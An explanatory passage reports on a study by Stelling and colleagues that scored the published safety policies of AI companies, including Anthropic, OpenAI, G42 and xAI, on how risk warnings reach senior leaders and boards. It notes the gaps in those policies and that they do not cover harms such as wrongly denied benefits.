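The table shows three criteria that affect whether a warning reaches the top of a company, for the seven companies whose scores on reporting Stelling and colleagues discuss. G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates, Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada.

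| Company | Reports on risk to senior management and the board | Oversight by a board committee | Staff can speak up safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 90% | 25% |
| G42 | 50% | 10% or less | 90% |
| Amazon | 50% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 90% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 0% | 10% or less | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% or less | 10% or less |

The scores show gaps between reporting a risk and deciding what to do about it. Naver's policy gives its board the final decision but describes few ways for information about risks to reach the board. xAI promises to protect whistleblowers but describes no regular reporting to its leaders. Nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on oversight by a board committee.

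The policies also differ in what triggers a report. At Amazon, the team that tests a model reports to senior leaders when a result exceeds a critical threshold, so the policy doesn't guarantee that leaders hear about a result just below it. G42 promises reports at least every six months, whatever the results. A fixed schedule also helps in an office that uses AI, because a supervisor who must report every quarter can't decide that a problem is too small to mention.

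Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in public, not what they do, so a company with a low score may have good internal reporting that it doesn't describe. Companies have also been changing their policies. Anthropic, for example, published a new version of its policy while the researchers were still writing.

Even a perfect score would do little to help benefit applicants. The policies cover catastrophic risks, such as help with building biological weapons, so a developer could follow its policy fully without its board ever hearing that a customer's office had wrongly denied people benefits.
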